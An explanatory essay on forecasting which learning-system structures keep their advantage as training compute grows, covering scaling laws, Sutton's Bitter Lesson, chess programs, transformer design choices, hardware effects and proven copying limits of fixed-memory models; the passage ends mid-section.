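# Predicting which structures in a learning system will scale well with compute

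## What it means to scale well, and to know it in advance

A machine-learning system learns a task by adjusting a large set of numbers, its parameters, until its outputs fit a set of examples. People decide almost everything else, including how the parameters connect, which procedure adjusts them, and whether the system searches several steps ahead before it answers. Any such choice that makes the system favour some solutions, or some ways of computing, over others is a piece of structure. Designers usually choose structure based on training runs small enough to repeat, then use far more compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that training takes) for the final run. They would like to know beforehand whether the structure will still help at that scale.

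The two budgets can differ enormously. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, which compounds to more than a thousandfold in five years. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that, over the long run, general methods tend to overtake methods built on human knowledge of a field. If some structures lose their advantage as compute grows and others don't, it would be very useful to know which are which before paying for the large run.

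### Convolution, attention and a chess evaluation

If a plain network layer turns a 32 by 32 pixel image into another grid of the same size, every output has a separate weight for every input, which makes 1,024 × 1,024 weights, or about a million. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch, say 3 by 3 pixels, and uses the same nine weights at every position. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes convolution as removing parameters from the plain network and tying the remaining ones together. The designer has built in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a shape is the same wherever it appears.

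Most current language models are transformers, a neural network design whose characteristic part is attention. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each position. For each position, an attention layer computes match scores with the other available positions, turns the scores into weights, and adds in a weighted mix of information from those positions. In a model that predicts the next token, only earlier positions are available. A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately, and the network stacks many such pairs of layers.

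In full attention, each position can draw on every position available to it, so longer texts take more computation per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of operations needed to process one token at roughly 2N + 2·n·T·d, where N is the number of parameters, n the number of layers, T the length of the text in tokens and d the width of the network. Summed over the whole text, the second term grows with the square of the length. It hardly matters for short texts, and Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their compute estimates. The two terms become equal when the text has about twelve times as many tokens as the network is wide, or some 49,000 tokens for a width of 4,096. Linear attention avoids this growth by summarising earlier text in a memory of fixed size. One example is the Performer, which *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*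 (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared with other designs. Its computation per token stays constant as the text gets longer, but it loses any information the summary leaves out.

A chess evaluation function is a cruder kind of structure. A chess program searches through sequences of moves and scores each resulting position. A programmer can write the scoring function by hand, counting a pawn as 1, a knight as 3 and a rook as 5, and subtracting something for an exposed king. This function encodes knowledge of the game itself, whereas convolution encodes only something about how pictures are laid out, and attention encodes very little about language.

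Even a structure that assumes very little still assumes something. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) lists attention among the currently used inductive biases, which are the preferences among solutions that a structure creates before the learner has seen any data. Attention's bias is a symmetry. If the input tokens are shuffled, the outputs are shuffled in the same way, so designers have to supply word order separately. The paper also concludes from the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about all learning algorithms, that generalisation requires some set of preferences and that every learner does better on some kinds of data and worse on others. Preferences are needed because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules that disagree about the next case, and something has to choose among them. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*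 (2023) treats bias and training data as two sources of the information that narrows down the candidate rules. Designers therefore can't avoid structure, but they can choose which structure to use and how much to leave for the data to determine.

### Hard constraints and soft preferences

A hard constraint makes some solutions impossible, while a soft preference only makes them less likely. The convolutional layer above has a hard constraint, because however much data it sees, it can't apply one set of weights in the top left corner and another in the bottom right. A chess evaluation with fixed numbers is even more constrained, since it learns nothing. Wilson sketches a soft version of convolution that keeps the plain layer with its million weights but, during training, penalises the weights that convolution would have removed and the differences between weights that it would have tied.

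In his simpler running example, he fits curves with a 15th-order polynomial, f(x) = Σ w_j·x^j, and adds a penalty of Σ γ^j·w_j², with γ greater than 1, so that weights on higher powers of x are penalised more heavily. The penalty favours a straight line if the points lie on one, but the model can still use higher powers when fitting the data requires them. He compared this curve with a second-order polynomial (the hard constraint) and an unpenalised 15th-order one on three problems of differing complexity. The penalised version did as well as or better than both at every size of training set. Wilson concludes that restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable.

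Preferring soft constraints to hard ones is attractive advice for generalisation, but it leaves out the compute that hard constraints can save. The soft version of convolution still multiplies through a million weights, while the hard version does nine multiplications at each of 1,024 positions, or about nine thousand in all. When compute is scarce, a hard constraint can be worth having for the savings alone, even if it is slightly false.

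### The scaling law

To say that a structure "scales well" one needs a measure of quality and a curve of that measure against compute. The usual measure is the loss, the model's average prediction error on held-out data, where lower is better. For a language model the error on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over large ranges of compute C, the loss tends to follow a curve of this form:

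L(C) = E + A·C^(-a)

A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. E is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches but never goes below. The remainder, A·C^(-a), is the reducible loss. A is its size when C equals one unit, and the scaling exponent a determines how fast it falls as C grows. With a = 0.15, ten times the compute removes about 29% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about a hundred times the compute. Taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − a·log C, a straight line with slope −a. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which sets out this derivation, treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a theorem, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

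For a transformer, C is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues get the six by counting operations. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token on the forward pass, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations. Compute-optimal training means choosing the numbers of parameters and tokens that give the lowest loss for a given compute budget. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They trained their own model, Chinchilla, on 20 tokens per parameter (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens).

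The single curve in C doesn't show how each compute budget was split between parameters and training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a law with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D, L(N, D) = E + A₁/N^α + A₂/D^β, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. If every budget is split optimally, the two exponents combine into a single exponent for compute, αβ/(α + β), or about 0.15. A design trained with a poor split can appear to scale badly even if it would scale well with a better one.

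### How a structure can help

Two designs can differ in E, A and a. If the new structure only lowers A, it reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss by the same factor at every budget. Gundlach and colleagues express this as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor f(C) such that the new design trained with C/f(C) matches the old one trained with C. When both designs have the same E and a, f = (A_old/A_new)^(1/a), which does not depend on C. At a = 0.15, cutting A by a tenth is equivalent to roughly doubling compute.

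A larger exponent gives an advantage that grows. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters alongside LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory of fixed size. They fitted exponents of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. On those fits the transformer's compute-equivalent gain grows as about C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. A transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017 came out at 0.089, which makes those four together something close to a constant head start. (Comparing A tells one little when exponents differ. In these fits the transformer's A is more than double the LSTM's, though its fitted loss is lower throughout the range they measured.)

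Long extrapolations from such exponents are fragile. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold over an LSTM at 2023 compute budgets. If the gap between the two exponents is off by a quarter, the estimate could be as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold, even when the curve is fixed to match the loss measured at 10^16 FLOPs.

It is less obvious how a structure could lower E, but letting the predictor see more text may do it. Hoffmann and colleagues read E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain for an ideal predictor, and Gundlach and colleagues take it to be the same for every model on a given dataset, which would mean that no design could change it. But how unpredictable the next token is depends on how much text the predictor sees. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026)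 uses the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens, which never rises as n grows. A design that sees only the last n tokens therefore has a floor on its loss that no amount of compute will lower, and a design that sees further may have a lower one. A hard constraint that excludes the true rule also leaves some error that training cannot remove, and a fitted curve will count that error as part of E.

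E is hard to measure because it describes a limit that nobody reaches. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted 1.69, while Gundlach and colleagues report that a later team got 1.8 from the same data. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) drops the constant to make designs easier to compare, but without it, a difference in limits will appear as a difference in exponents.

The comparisons so far count operations, but developers pay for chips and time, so a structure that needs fewer operations helps little unless hardware can run it efficiently. Tay and colleagues tested the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly. Their large version needed about a fifth fewer operations per forward pass than the large ordinary transformer, but it trained at 1.6 steps per second instead of 3.6, which means the chips performed operations at little more than a third of the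 rate. Developers also pay to run a model after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they deliberately train some models far past the compute-optimal point to get a small model that is cheap to run.

### A worked crossover

Suppose we know how loss falls with compute for two designs. The general design has a loss of 1.7 + 2.0·c^(-0.15), and the structured one has a loss of 1.9 + 1.6·c^(-0.17), where c is compute as a multiple of the smallest run's. These numbers are invented.

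| Compute c | General design | Structured design | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | 3.50 | structured |
| 100 | 2.70 | 2.63 | structured |
| 2,000 | 2.34 | 2.34 | about equal |
| 10,000 | 2.20 | 2.23 | general |
| 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 2.05 | general |

The crossover is the amount of compute at which one design overtakes another, here about c = 2,000. A team that tested only at c = 1 would have found that the structured design helped as much as doubling the compute, and might well have built the large model on it. Experiments have also found that the best design at one size is not always the best at another.

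The structured design has the smaller A and the larger exponent, but it does worse at every budget beyond the crossover because its limit is higher. Ranking the designs by exponent alone would therefore pick the wrong one for those budgets. Past roughly c = 4.6 million, the general design drops below 1.9, the structured design's limit, so no amount of compute lets the structured design match it.

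### What "in advance" can mean

In the strictest sense, knowing in advance means predicting how well a structure will scale from its design alone, without data or training. Some properties can be deduced this way. For example, linear attention has a fixed-size memory, so it cannot hold an arbitrarily long text word for word. But we can't yet deduce from this how much the limit increases the loss.

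A weaker requirement lets the predictor use knowledge of the data and the hardware as well. If the next token rarely depends on exact wording from far back, the fixed memory does little harm, so the same layer can suit some kinds of text better than others. If the chips run linear attention quickly, the money saved can go toward more training, and linear attention might perform better for the same budget.

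The most permissive reading allows small training runs, so one can train both designs at several small sizes, fit a curve to each and extend the curves. This would work in the invented example, where the structured design's lead shrinks from 0.20 at c = 1 to 0.13 at c = 10 and 0.07 at c = 100. That trend is a reason to doubt that the lead will last, and no single comparison could show it. Real runs are noisier. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters while varying how many combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, chosen before training) they tried at each size. They could not see a scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations, and they got an accurate one only with 256.

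The answer may differ between these readings, and the last is not always the most informative. Small runs can settle questions of degree that reasoning about the design cannot. But a proof about the design can reveal a floor that only matters at budgets far beyond the small runs, and the curves fitted to those runs would show no sign of it.

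## The historical record and the rules of thumb drawn from it

A designer who has neither a proof nor a set of small runs can still look at which structures kept their advantage as compute grew in the past. The best-known attempt to draw a rule from that history is *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn by trial and error from rewards).

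### The bitter lesson

Sutton starts from four observations about seventy years of AI research:

- Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their systems.
- This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
- In the long run the improvement levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way of further progress.
- The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

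In terms of loss curves, he is claiming that there is always a crossover, and that the more general design is ahead after it.

His explanation is the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if the available compute were constant, which would make adding knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But compute doesn't stay constant for long. Hyung Won Chung, in *Stanford CS25*, a 2024 lecture he gave while at OpenAI, estimates that the same money buys about ten times as much compute every five years. At that rate, compute grows about 2.5-fold over a two-year project, which clever use of domain knowledge might well match, but 10,000-fold over twenty years.

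Sutton concedes that building in human knowledge and relying on methods that scale with compute need not conflict in principle. He thinks they tend to conflict in practice because time spent on one is time not spent on the other, people become committed to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

He gives four cases. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed about twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and they lost to hidden Markov models, which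 treat speech as a chain of unobserved states and estimate the probabilities from recordings. Anna Rogers (2026), a critic of the lesson, quotes the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek's quip that his recogniser improved whenever he fired a linguist. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges, generalised cylinders or hand-designed image features. Researchers later replaced all of these with neural networks that use only convolution and certain invariances.

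Sutton also identifies search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much compute they get. A list of chess piece values doesn't, because adding up the pieces takes the same few operations on any computer, so a faster machine just gets the same answer sooner. A search can use the extra speed to look further ahead, and a learning program can use it to study more games.

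### What an observer could have inferred in 1997

A conventional chess program uses an evaluation function to score the positions at the end of its search, then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. Hsu (1999) notes in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that with enough computing power the function would only need to recognise wins, draws and losses, because the program could follow every line to the end of the game. Any other chess knowledge in the function compensates for search the program can't complete. So with unlimited compute, the bitter lesson is true of chess. But *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, gives the number of chess positions as 10^47, and a machine examining 200 million a second would need more than 10^31 years to visit each of them once.

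Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, searched a sustained 200 million positions a second using 480 custom chips designed by Hsu. It also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. Michael Nielsen, writing about Sutton's essay as a self-described non-expert outsider, points out that Deep Blue evaluated positions with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. One feature applied to a rook with a pawn in front of it. If the pawn might clear the file by capturing something, the program gave the rook about half the credit it would get on an open file. The Deep Blue team considered this feature critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

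The team arrived at this design after Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996. The match was level after four games, but Kasparov then worked out the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone had not been enough, and for the rematch the team's first aim was to fit as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible onto the chip. In their slides for the Hot Chips conference, they called chip speed "secondary". They believed that more software work could make the system two to four times faster, but they worked on chess knowledge instead.

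Experts still disagreed after the match about what had won it. Fogel, Hays and colleagues (2004), in *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, attributed fifty years of progress in computer chess mostly to faster hardware and straightforward software optimisation. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, credited better understanding of the problems and major algorithmic insights as well as hardware. I think Schaeffer's account fits the numbers in Hsu's article better, because some of the ideas there are worth enormous amounts of compute.

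Alpha-beta pruning stops examining a line of play once the program finds one reply that refutes it. With well-ordered moves, it lets a program search about twice as deep with the same amount of computation, so examining N positions gives the same result as examining about N² without pruning. Its compute-equivalent gain therefore grows with the budget. In an early measurement that Hsu cites, quiescence search, which follows captures past the normal depth limit, performed as well as searching four plies deeper (two moves by each side). Quiescence search multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four, whereas four more plies can multiply it by up to a thousand, so the saving could reach 250-fold or more. People devised both methods by reasoning about games, and neither became obsolete when computers got faster.

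An observer in 1997 could reasonably have inferred that deeper search would keep making chess programs stronger, a trend Hsu traces back to the late 1970s. TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon in the early 1990s by playing itself, also hinted that learning might replace hand-written evaluation. Sutton later described the Go program AlphaGo as largely a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon. But the best evidence from chess, Deep Blue's loss to Kasparov in 1996 and its win in 1997, suggested that adding more expert knowledge would help.

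Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules and self-play, with no hand-engineered features. It also searched far less than its rivals. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) gives its speed in chess as 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program. Most of the improvement came from a learned evaluation of each position, which takes much more compute than a hand-written one, so extrapolating from Deep Blue to ever faster search would have given the wrong prediction of where the compute would go. Sutton's criterion covers both search and learning, so it fits Deep Blue and AlphaZero equally well, but a team in 1997 couldn't have used it to decide how to divide its effort between search and learning.

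### "Ultimately" has no date

Sutton claims that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective. Nielsen's main objection is that "ultimately" could mean five years, or twenty, or a hundred. He guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that Deep Blue would have trounced an AlphaZero-style system in 1997, when a hybrid of knowledge and search was the best approach. If he is right, the Deep Blue team chose correctly for the resources they had, even though their evaluation function had no long-term future.

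The bitter lesson implies that there is a crossover but not where it is, which a designer needs to know. At Chung's rate of tenfold every five years, misjudging the crossover by a factor of a hundred in compute means misjudging its date by ten years.

General methods may never overtake some kinds of built-in knowledge, however much compute they get. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that certain problems, such as lattice field theory, are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when researchers build in the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind replied that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This rule is more useful than the claim that general methods "ultimately" win, because a designer can check beforehand whether the knowledge is exact.

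An exact constraint doesn't guarantee a lasting advantage, though. Go has an exact symmetry, since rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. *Learning to Play* reports that AlphaZero didn't use this symmetry and still slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero, its Go-only predecessor. The two programs differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that the symmetry was useless, but a system with enough compute could evidently do without it. A correct constraint doesn't rule out the right answer, but it may help less as the learner gets better at finding that answer without it.

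Nielsen comes to think it is a mistake to expect reliable conclusions from first principles here. He treats the lesson as a heuristic to keep in mind and says one has to "proceed empirically".

### Add structure now, remove it later

Chung accepts Sutton's lesson but gives compute a more explicit role. He takes the crossover, where a less structured method overtakes a more structured one as compute grows, and adds a third method with even less structure. This method may eventually beat both, but only with more compute than anyone has yet. So the best amount of structure depends on the current compute, data and algorithms, and going straight to the most general method won't work. Chung advises researchers to add the structure they need now and remove it later. He thinks they are good at adding structure but bad at removing it, partly because a new component is easier to publish than the removal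 of an old one.

Work on other kinds of knowledge suggests the same pattern. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that explicit symbols and rules became central to computing because limited computation forced drastic simplification. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which concepts compensate for scarce data. Their value first rises as data increase, then falls, and is lost once data are abundant. If anything similar holds for network designs, a structure whose benefit grows across a few small runs might still become useless in larger ones.

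Chung's worked example is the transformer. The original 2017 version, built for tasks like translation, had two stacks of layers, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processed the input sentence, with each position drawing on every other. The decoder generated the output one token at a time and used the encoder's output through an extra mechanism called cross-attention. Most current language models are decoder-only. They join input and output into one sequence and process it with a single stack in which each position draws only on earlier ones. Chung converts the first design into the second by removing four differences.

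| What differs | Encoder-decoder | Decoder-only | Chung's view of the extra structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| How output draws on input | separate cross-attention | the same attention does both jobs | the two can share parameters |
| Parameters for input and output | separate | shared | suits translation, unnatural for general models |
| Which input layer the output consults | always the encoder's last | the same layer | harmless at 24 layers, perhaps a bottleneck in much deeper networks |
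| Attention within the input | both directions | earlier positions only | very useful in 2018, matters little at scale |

Chung's best evidence concerns separate parameters for input and output. He and his colleagues at Google fine-tuned two families of models on 1,832 academic tasks, spending about 99% of their time on the decoder-only family, PaLM, and three days on the encoder-decoder family, T5. T5 gained much more. He hypothesizes that this is because academic tasks pair long inputs with short answers (long answers are hard to grade), which suits separate parameters. In a chat, the model's answer in one turn becomes part of the input to the next, so the separation makes little sense.

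He recalls that two-way attention added perhaps 20 points on a question-answering test in 2018, but made little difference when his team tried it in later fine-tuning. He calls this experience "highly anecdotal". Two-way attention also requires more computation in a chat. Every new turn changes what the earlier words can attend to, so the model has to encode the whole conversation again, while a one-way model can reuse its earlier results.

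Someone using Chung's principle in 2017 mostly could not have predicted which of these structures to remove. His case against separate parameters depends on people's interest moving from translation to conversation, and part of his case against two-way attention depends on the cost of serving chats. Neither follows from having more compute. His worry about the encoder's last layer concerns networks far deeper than the ones he had tried. Only his claim that scale made two-way attention unnecessary fits the principle directly, and he learned that from an experiment.

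It isn't clear which of the two designs has less structure. A network with separate parameters for input and output could learn to make them identical, and a network with two-way attention could learn to ignore later words. The decoder-only design forces both outcomes. Convolution counts as a constraint because it ties weights and removes connections, and by that standard the decoder-only transformer is the more constrained design in those respects. Chung counts it as simpler because it assumes less about the task, which is also a sensible meaning of "less structure". A designer who wants to apply the principle beforehand has to choose between these meanings, and they can lead to opposite changes.

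The exercise does give a designer a good list of things to test. For each component, the designer can ask what assumption it builds in, whether that assumption still matches the task, and whether the component made up for a shortage that no longer exists.

### The part played by hardware

Sutton and Chung both treat compute as a single quantity that any design can use. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that designs often won because they suited the hardware and software of the time, not because they were better than the alternatives.

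Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers developed several versions of backpropagation between the 1960s and the 1980s, and had combined it with convolution by 1989. Deep networks won wide acceptance only about three decades after most of the methods behind them existed. Ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications that these networks need, and the favoured programming languages of AI, LISP and Prolog, suited systems of logical rules. In the 2000s, researchers repurposed graphics chips developed for video games and animation. Hooker cites a 2012 Google system that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats. A system published a year later did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

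This complicates Sutton's account. Neural networks are his example of a general method that wins when compute gets cheap, but they looked like a failure for decades, and cheaper computation wasn't enough to change that while it came from the wrong kind of chip. Someone following the rule "back whatever improves with compute" in 1990 would have needed to foresee the graphics chip. Some methods that lost out may also have done so for reasons that had little to do with how they scale. Capsule networks, a vision design meant to handle rotation and the arrangement of parts better than convolution does, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that now dominate AI. Hooker admits that it is hard to tell how such an idea would have done on different hardware.

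A structure that succeeds is then more likely to have chips designed for it, which helps it succeed further. By Hooker's figures, a new generation of chip costs $30–80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and pays off only if it is used for more than three years, so manufacturers optimise for designs that are already popular. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that chips tuned for transformers will hold back text diffusion models, which might turn out better in the long run. Researchers also have some influence on which hardware gets built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, partly to create a market for it. The long lead times do help a designer planning the next large run. The chips for that run probably exist already or are well into development, so the designer can often tell whether they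 will run a structure efficiently, even when nobody knows how its loss will scale.

### Hindsight and relabelling

Sutton chose his cases after he knew how they had turned out. Judging how reliable his rule is also requires cases where built-in knowledge remained useful and cases where researchers scaled up a general method without success. Nielsen gives some examples of the first kind. Nobody trains a neural network to serve as an operating system or a pocket calculator, and in factoring large integers, algorithms based on human understanding have improved results far more than faster hardware has. Nielsen suspects that people who dismiss these examples as not being AI problems define AI problems as the ones on which hand-built methods struggle, which would make the rule true by definition.

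One attempt at a more systematic test is a study of twenty years of papers from CVPR, a major computer vision conference. According to the encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson*, the study found "a strong adherence" to the lesson's principles. This is better evidence than four chosen examples, but conference papers show only what researchers adopted and reviewers accepted. They can't show what the abandoned approaches would have achieved with the same compute and effort. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general models, concludes that the controlled experiments needed to settle the matter are still missing.

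The other weakness is that people can call a design "general" after it has succeeded. In 2017, one could have described attention as a device for translation, based on the insight that each output word depends on particular input words. After it had worked for text, images and much else, it looked like a general way of letting elements of a sequence interact. Sutton's essay has a similar problem with convolution. He lists space and symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in, yet praises vision networks that use convolution, which builds in an assumption about space and a symmetry. Since every learner needs some built-in preferences, freedom from human assumptions can't distinguish designs that succeed from those that fail.

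Defenders of the lesson can reasonably reply that the test is whether a method turns additional compute into better performance without further human work, not how general the method is. We can apply this test before we know which method wins. On a machine a thousand times faster, Deep Blue would still have had the same 8,000 features until someone wrote more, while TD-Gammon could have played more games against itself. Convolution and attention both pass, because the network still learns its content through training. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes knowledge from specialisation: designers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

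The reply keeps the lesson from being empty but makes it much less ambitious. The lesson still rules out hand-written content that can't grow. However, almost every design now under serious consideration is a learner, and the test doesn't rank learners. Encoder-decoder and decoder-only transformers both pass it. LSTMs and transformers also both pass, although Gundlach and colleagues measured clearly different scaling exponents for them.

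### Applying the rule to language models

Sutton disagrees with the many people who cite his essay as a reason to keep scaling large language models. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models are clearly a way of using massive computation, but also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, since they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the knowledge-based approach that eventually loses.

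Patel asked why one couldn't start with a language model and then train it on experience. Sutton answered that in every earlier case researchers could have started with human knowledge and added the scalable method afterwards, but that in practice this had always turned out badly, he speculated because people get locked into the approach they know. Go gives him some support, since AlphaGo first learned from databases of games and AlphaZero did better without them. Deep Blue fits his claim less well, because it combined knowledge with search and beat the world champion.

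Rogers agrees with Sutton that language models depend on human knowledge but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, she argues that games are a poor analogy. A Go program can generate as many games as needed, all equally informative, but a person has to write each text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. She thinks scaling has increased the dependence on human-made material, and that this dependence is unavoidable when human knowledge is a large part of what the model must learn. In her view, better models will need better human contributions indefinitely.

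These people differ about whether training text counts as built-in knowledge or as data that a general method learns from. The success of language models supports the bitter lesson if the text is data, but if it is built-in knowledge, the lesson predicts that more general methods will overtake them. The 2019 essay doesn't settle this, because its examples mostly concern knowledge that researchers put into a program by hand. The same ambiguity affects newer training methods. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes companies that build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. The model learns by trial and error, as Sutton recommends, but people select and construct the tasks one by one, which looks a lot like the hand-building he warns against.

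A rule that gives opposite forecasts for the same system, depending on how one describes it, is little help in predicting that system's future. Sutton's forecast can still be tested, because it will have been wrong if systems that learn mainly from experience fail to overtake those that start from human text. He also told Patel that the lesson was an empirical observation about seventy years of history and doesn't necessarily apply to the next seventy.

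## What a design cannot do: proofs and small artificial tasks

A mathematical proof about a design doesn't depend on how earlier designs performed. The most useful proofs show that a design can't do some task, no matter how much data and compute its developers use to train it. Designers can also train very small models on artificial tasks to see which skills a design is slow to learn.

### The copying limit

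Suppose a model reads a text once, keeps b bits of memory about it, and must then write the text out again. Its memory can be in at most 2^b different states. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^n possible texts of n tokens. If the model always writes the most probable token, two texts that leave its memory in the same state lead to the same output, and at least one of the copies is wrong. So the model can copy at most 2^b texts correctly, and it can't copy all V^n of them once

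n·log2(V) > b

If a model has 1 MiB of memory (8,388,608 bits) and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token carries log2(65,536) = 16 bits, so the limit is 8,388,608 / 16 = 524,288 tokens. The model can copy at most 1 in 65,536 of the texts that are one token over the limit, and at most 1 in 4.3 billion of those that are two tokens over.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved this in *Repeat After Me* (2024) for every model with a fixed-size memory, including LSTMs, linear attention and state-space models such as Mamba, which update their memory at each token by a simple rule. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound, because parameters have the same values for every text and can't record which one the model has just read. Only a larger memory raises the limit, however long the model trains.

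Full attention avoids the limit because it stores a set of numbers for every position, so its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues describe a two-layer transformer that copies by looking up the last few tokens it wrote, finding the same run in the original, and writing the token that came next. It makes a mistake only if the same run occurs twice. In a random text of n tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of size V, the chance that some run of k tokens repeats is below n²/V^k. For 524,288 tokens and runs of four, the chance is less than one in 67 million.

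The bound assumes that every sequence of tokens is equally likely. Real text is much more predictable, so a model could compress it and fit more into the same memory. The limit for English prose is therefore higher than the formula gives, by an amount that depends on how well the model compresses the text.

### Models fail long before the limit

The proof shows what a memory can't hold, but not whether a model will learn in training to use the memory it has. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a thousand 32-bit numbers could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. They ran experiments to find out what models do in practice.

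They first trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. An LSTM of 40 million parameters, the largest they managed to train, didn't learn the task at all. They then trained models on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones. Accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately for Mamba and the LSTM, but fell gradually for the transformers.

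They also compared two existing families of language models trained on the same collection of text, Pythia (which are transformers) and Mamba, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Given a list of at least 70 names and phone numbers, the smallest Pythia model found the right number more often than the largest Mamba. The same happened when the models had to repeat a passage of ordinary text, although the larger Mamba models had enough bits of memory to store it. Mamba generally had slightly lower loss, so a developer who compared only losses would have missed this weakness.

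On texts longer than those in training, the fixed-memory models did badly when the phrase to look up came after the text, because they had to select what to store before they had the phrase. They did perfectly when the phrase came first, because they only had to store it and check the text for it.

Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2 of a series, found the same weakness in much larger runs. He trained transformers and three kinds of fixed-memory model, all at 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens each. One test has five sentences that each give a person's year of birth, followed by a question about one of those people. With nothing in between, every model scored at least 99%. He then spread unrelated Wikipedia text among the sentences:

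| Unrelated text | 8B transformers | 8B fixed-memory models |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | at least 99.5% | 94.9–98.2% |
| 2,000 tokens | above 97% | at most 68.2% |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.6% (better of two) | at most 50.2% |

The copying limit can't explain these failures. The 8-billion-parameter fixed-memory models have 32 layers, each with a memory of about a million numbers. If each number holds 16 bits, the limit for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is more than 30 million tokens. The models became unreliable at 2,000 tokens, on a task that only requires them to remember five names and five years. So the proof is right about where these models are weak, but its limit is far above the length of text they can handle reliably.

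No amount of training can overcome a proven limit, but more training might fix a failure to learn. Allen-Zhu concludes only that these models learn the skill much more slowly than transformers do. He doesn't rule out that training on ten times as much text, or on a better mix of it, would make them reliable at 4,000 tokens.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Transformers have a different proven limit, on how many steps they can take in sequence. One example task is to work out where five cups end up after a long list of swaps, such as "exchange the first and the fourth". The obvious method is to go through the list in order, with each step depending on the one before. But a transformer layer handles all positions of the text at once, so a transformer with 32 layers has 32 steps in sequence, however long the list is.

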